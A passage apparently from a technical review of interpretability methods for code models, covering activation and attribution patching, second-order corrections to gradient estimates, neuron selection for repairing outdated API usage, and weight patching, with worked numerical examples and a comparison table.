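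Abdelsalam and colleagues patched only the residual stream and didn't measure attention, so their study doesn't compare patching with attention scores and can't show which heads moved the information to the carrier tokens. Path patching, which Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe as intervening on one chosen route through the network, could test which heads did. The snippets would also suit a comparison of attribution methods, because only one or two small changes in each pair can explain why the model's output differs.

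### Attribution patching

*Attribution patching*, the cheaper approximation mentioned earlier, estimates the effects of all patches from gradients. Let a be an activation in the original run, a + δ its value in the contrast run, and M the output measure, such as a logit difference. The exact effect of the patch and its estimate are

exact: M(a + δ) − M(a)

estimate: ∇M(a) · δ

The estimate multiplies the gradient by the change in the activation, much as gradient times input does for a token. It is accurate only if the output changes linearly as the activation moves from one value to the other.

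In the worked example, the gradient estimate is exact for the values, because the logit is linear in them when the attention weights stay fixed. It fails when a patch changes the attention. `strcpy` has a weight of 0.2 and a value of 3, and the logit is 0.4, so the gradient with respect to its raw attention score is 0.2 × (3 − 0.4) = 0.52. If a patch raises the raw score by 1, the estimated increase in the logit is 0.52, but the true increase is 0.67.

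Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured such errors for GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5, Gemma and Llama models. Across 14 combinations of model and task, the average error for the five model parts with the largest exact effects varied from 7% to 69% of the range of exact effects. None of the tasks involved code.

Most of the error came from how the rest of the network responded to the patch. The curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function had almost no correlation with the curvature of the whole path to the output (0.04), so looking at the neuron alone can't reveal which estimates are wrong. Zhang and Wang therefore add a second term that accounts for the whole path:

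corrected estimate = ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

H contains the second derivatives of M, and computing the extra term takes one more backward pass. When the raw score of `strcpy` rises by 1, the corrected estimate is 0.68 and the true change is 0.67. When it rises by 4, the true change is 2.38, the uncorrected estimate is 2.08, and the corrected estimate is 4.58. The correction can therefore make the estimate less accurate when the change is large, and splitting the change into several small steps reduces this problem.

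The same thing happened in Pythia-410M. In the table, "names" stands for sentences like the one about John and Mary, and "facts" for factual questions.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected, one step | Corrected, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
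| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | not feasible |

Integrated gradients, which here follows the path between the two activations, was about as accurate as the five-step correction. However, Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients would take about 25 days per task on one graphics processor for a model with 8 billion parameters. Neither method made the estimates for factual questions accurate.

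Attribution patching can miss an important head even when its overall ranking is good. On the names task in GPT-2, it found 95% of the 20 most important heads, but it underestimated one head's effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, while exact patching ranked it seventh. Zhang and Wang suggest dividing the size of the correction by the size of the estimate and checking any part with a high ratio. The missed head's ratio was 1.32, far above their threshold of 0.3.

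### Choosing neurons to repair

Gradient scores have also had a practical test on code models. When a library changes, a model trained on older code keeps using its functions in the old way. For example, `wait_for` no longer accepts a `loop` parameter, but a model may still pass it, writing a comma where a closing parenthesis should follow. In *Mind the Gaps*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repaired such errors by changing a few feed-forward neurons in three open code models, using one benchmark for Python and one for Rust.

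They ranked the neurons by how much each contributes directly to the difference between the logits of the right and the wrong token:

score = Σₜ |kₜ · (cₜ · w) / sₜ|

Here w is the vector the neuron adds to the residual stream when active, kₜ is how active it is when the model predicts token t, cₜ is the direction that separates the right token from the wrong one, and sₜ is the final rescaling. The sum runs over the tokens the model got wrong or only narrowly right. The score combines how active the neuron is with what it adds, like weight times value in the worked example.

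When used to select neurons, two gradient-based scores led to significantly worse repairs than the direct score in three of the six combinations of model and benchmark, and to comparable repairs in the other three. The direct score therefore seems the safer choice for repair.

This comparison doesn't show which score is more faithful. A neuron that didn't cause an error can still be easy to use for repairing it, since changing the neuron's output may outweigh the real cause. Gu and colleagues report an intersection over union of only 0.15 to 0.20 between the neurons blamed for a failure and those best suited to repairing it. If the two sets were the same size, they shared between a quarter and a third of their neurons.

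### One contrast at a time

Activation patching needs inputs whose tokens line up, which restricts the code researchers can study. Abdelsalam and colleagues had to find changes that all four models' tokenizers split into the same number of tokens. They caution that their design may not carry over to larger files or conflicts spread over several functions.

For defect detection, the obvious pair is a vulnerable function and its repaired version, but many fixes, like the one for `xmlStrncat`, add lines and so shift every later token. Researchers could instead make pairs by swapping one function call or variable name for another with the same number of tokens.

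Activation patching also requires a clear choice between two outputs, so for a summary researchers would have to pick one point in the summary and two words that could come next.

A patching result also applies only to the difference between the two inputs. In the docstring model, head 0.4 helps head 1.4 find the most recent line, but that line is in the same place in every contrast prompt. Conmy and colleagues left heads 0.2 and 0.4 out of their reference circuit because neither matters for these contrasts, although the model probably needs both to complete a docstring. The choice of replacement word also affects the result. Swapping `param` for `arg` was confusing at first because head 0.2 treats `param` differently from ordinary words.

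Finally, a part with a large patching effect may only pass on what earlier parts computed. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address this in *Weight Patching* by comparing a model before and after specialised training. They keep the input fixed, copy the trained weights of one head or neuron into the original model, and measure how much of the trained model's internal response this reproduces. In their tests on following instructions, the likely sources of the signal were in early layers, while heads in the middle layers mostly collected and forwarded it. Swapping the weights takes only one input, but the method still needs matched inputs because Sun and colleagues defined the internal response by comparing prompts with and without the instruction. A defect detector fine-tuned from CodeBERT already has an earlier version to compare it with.
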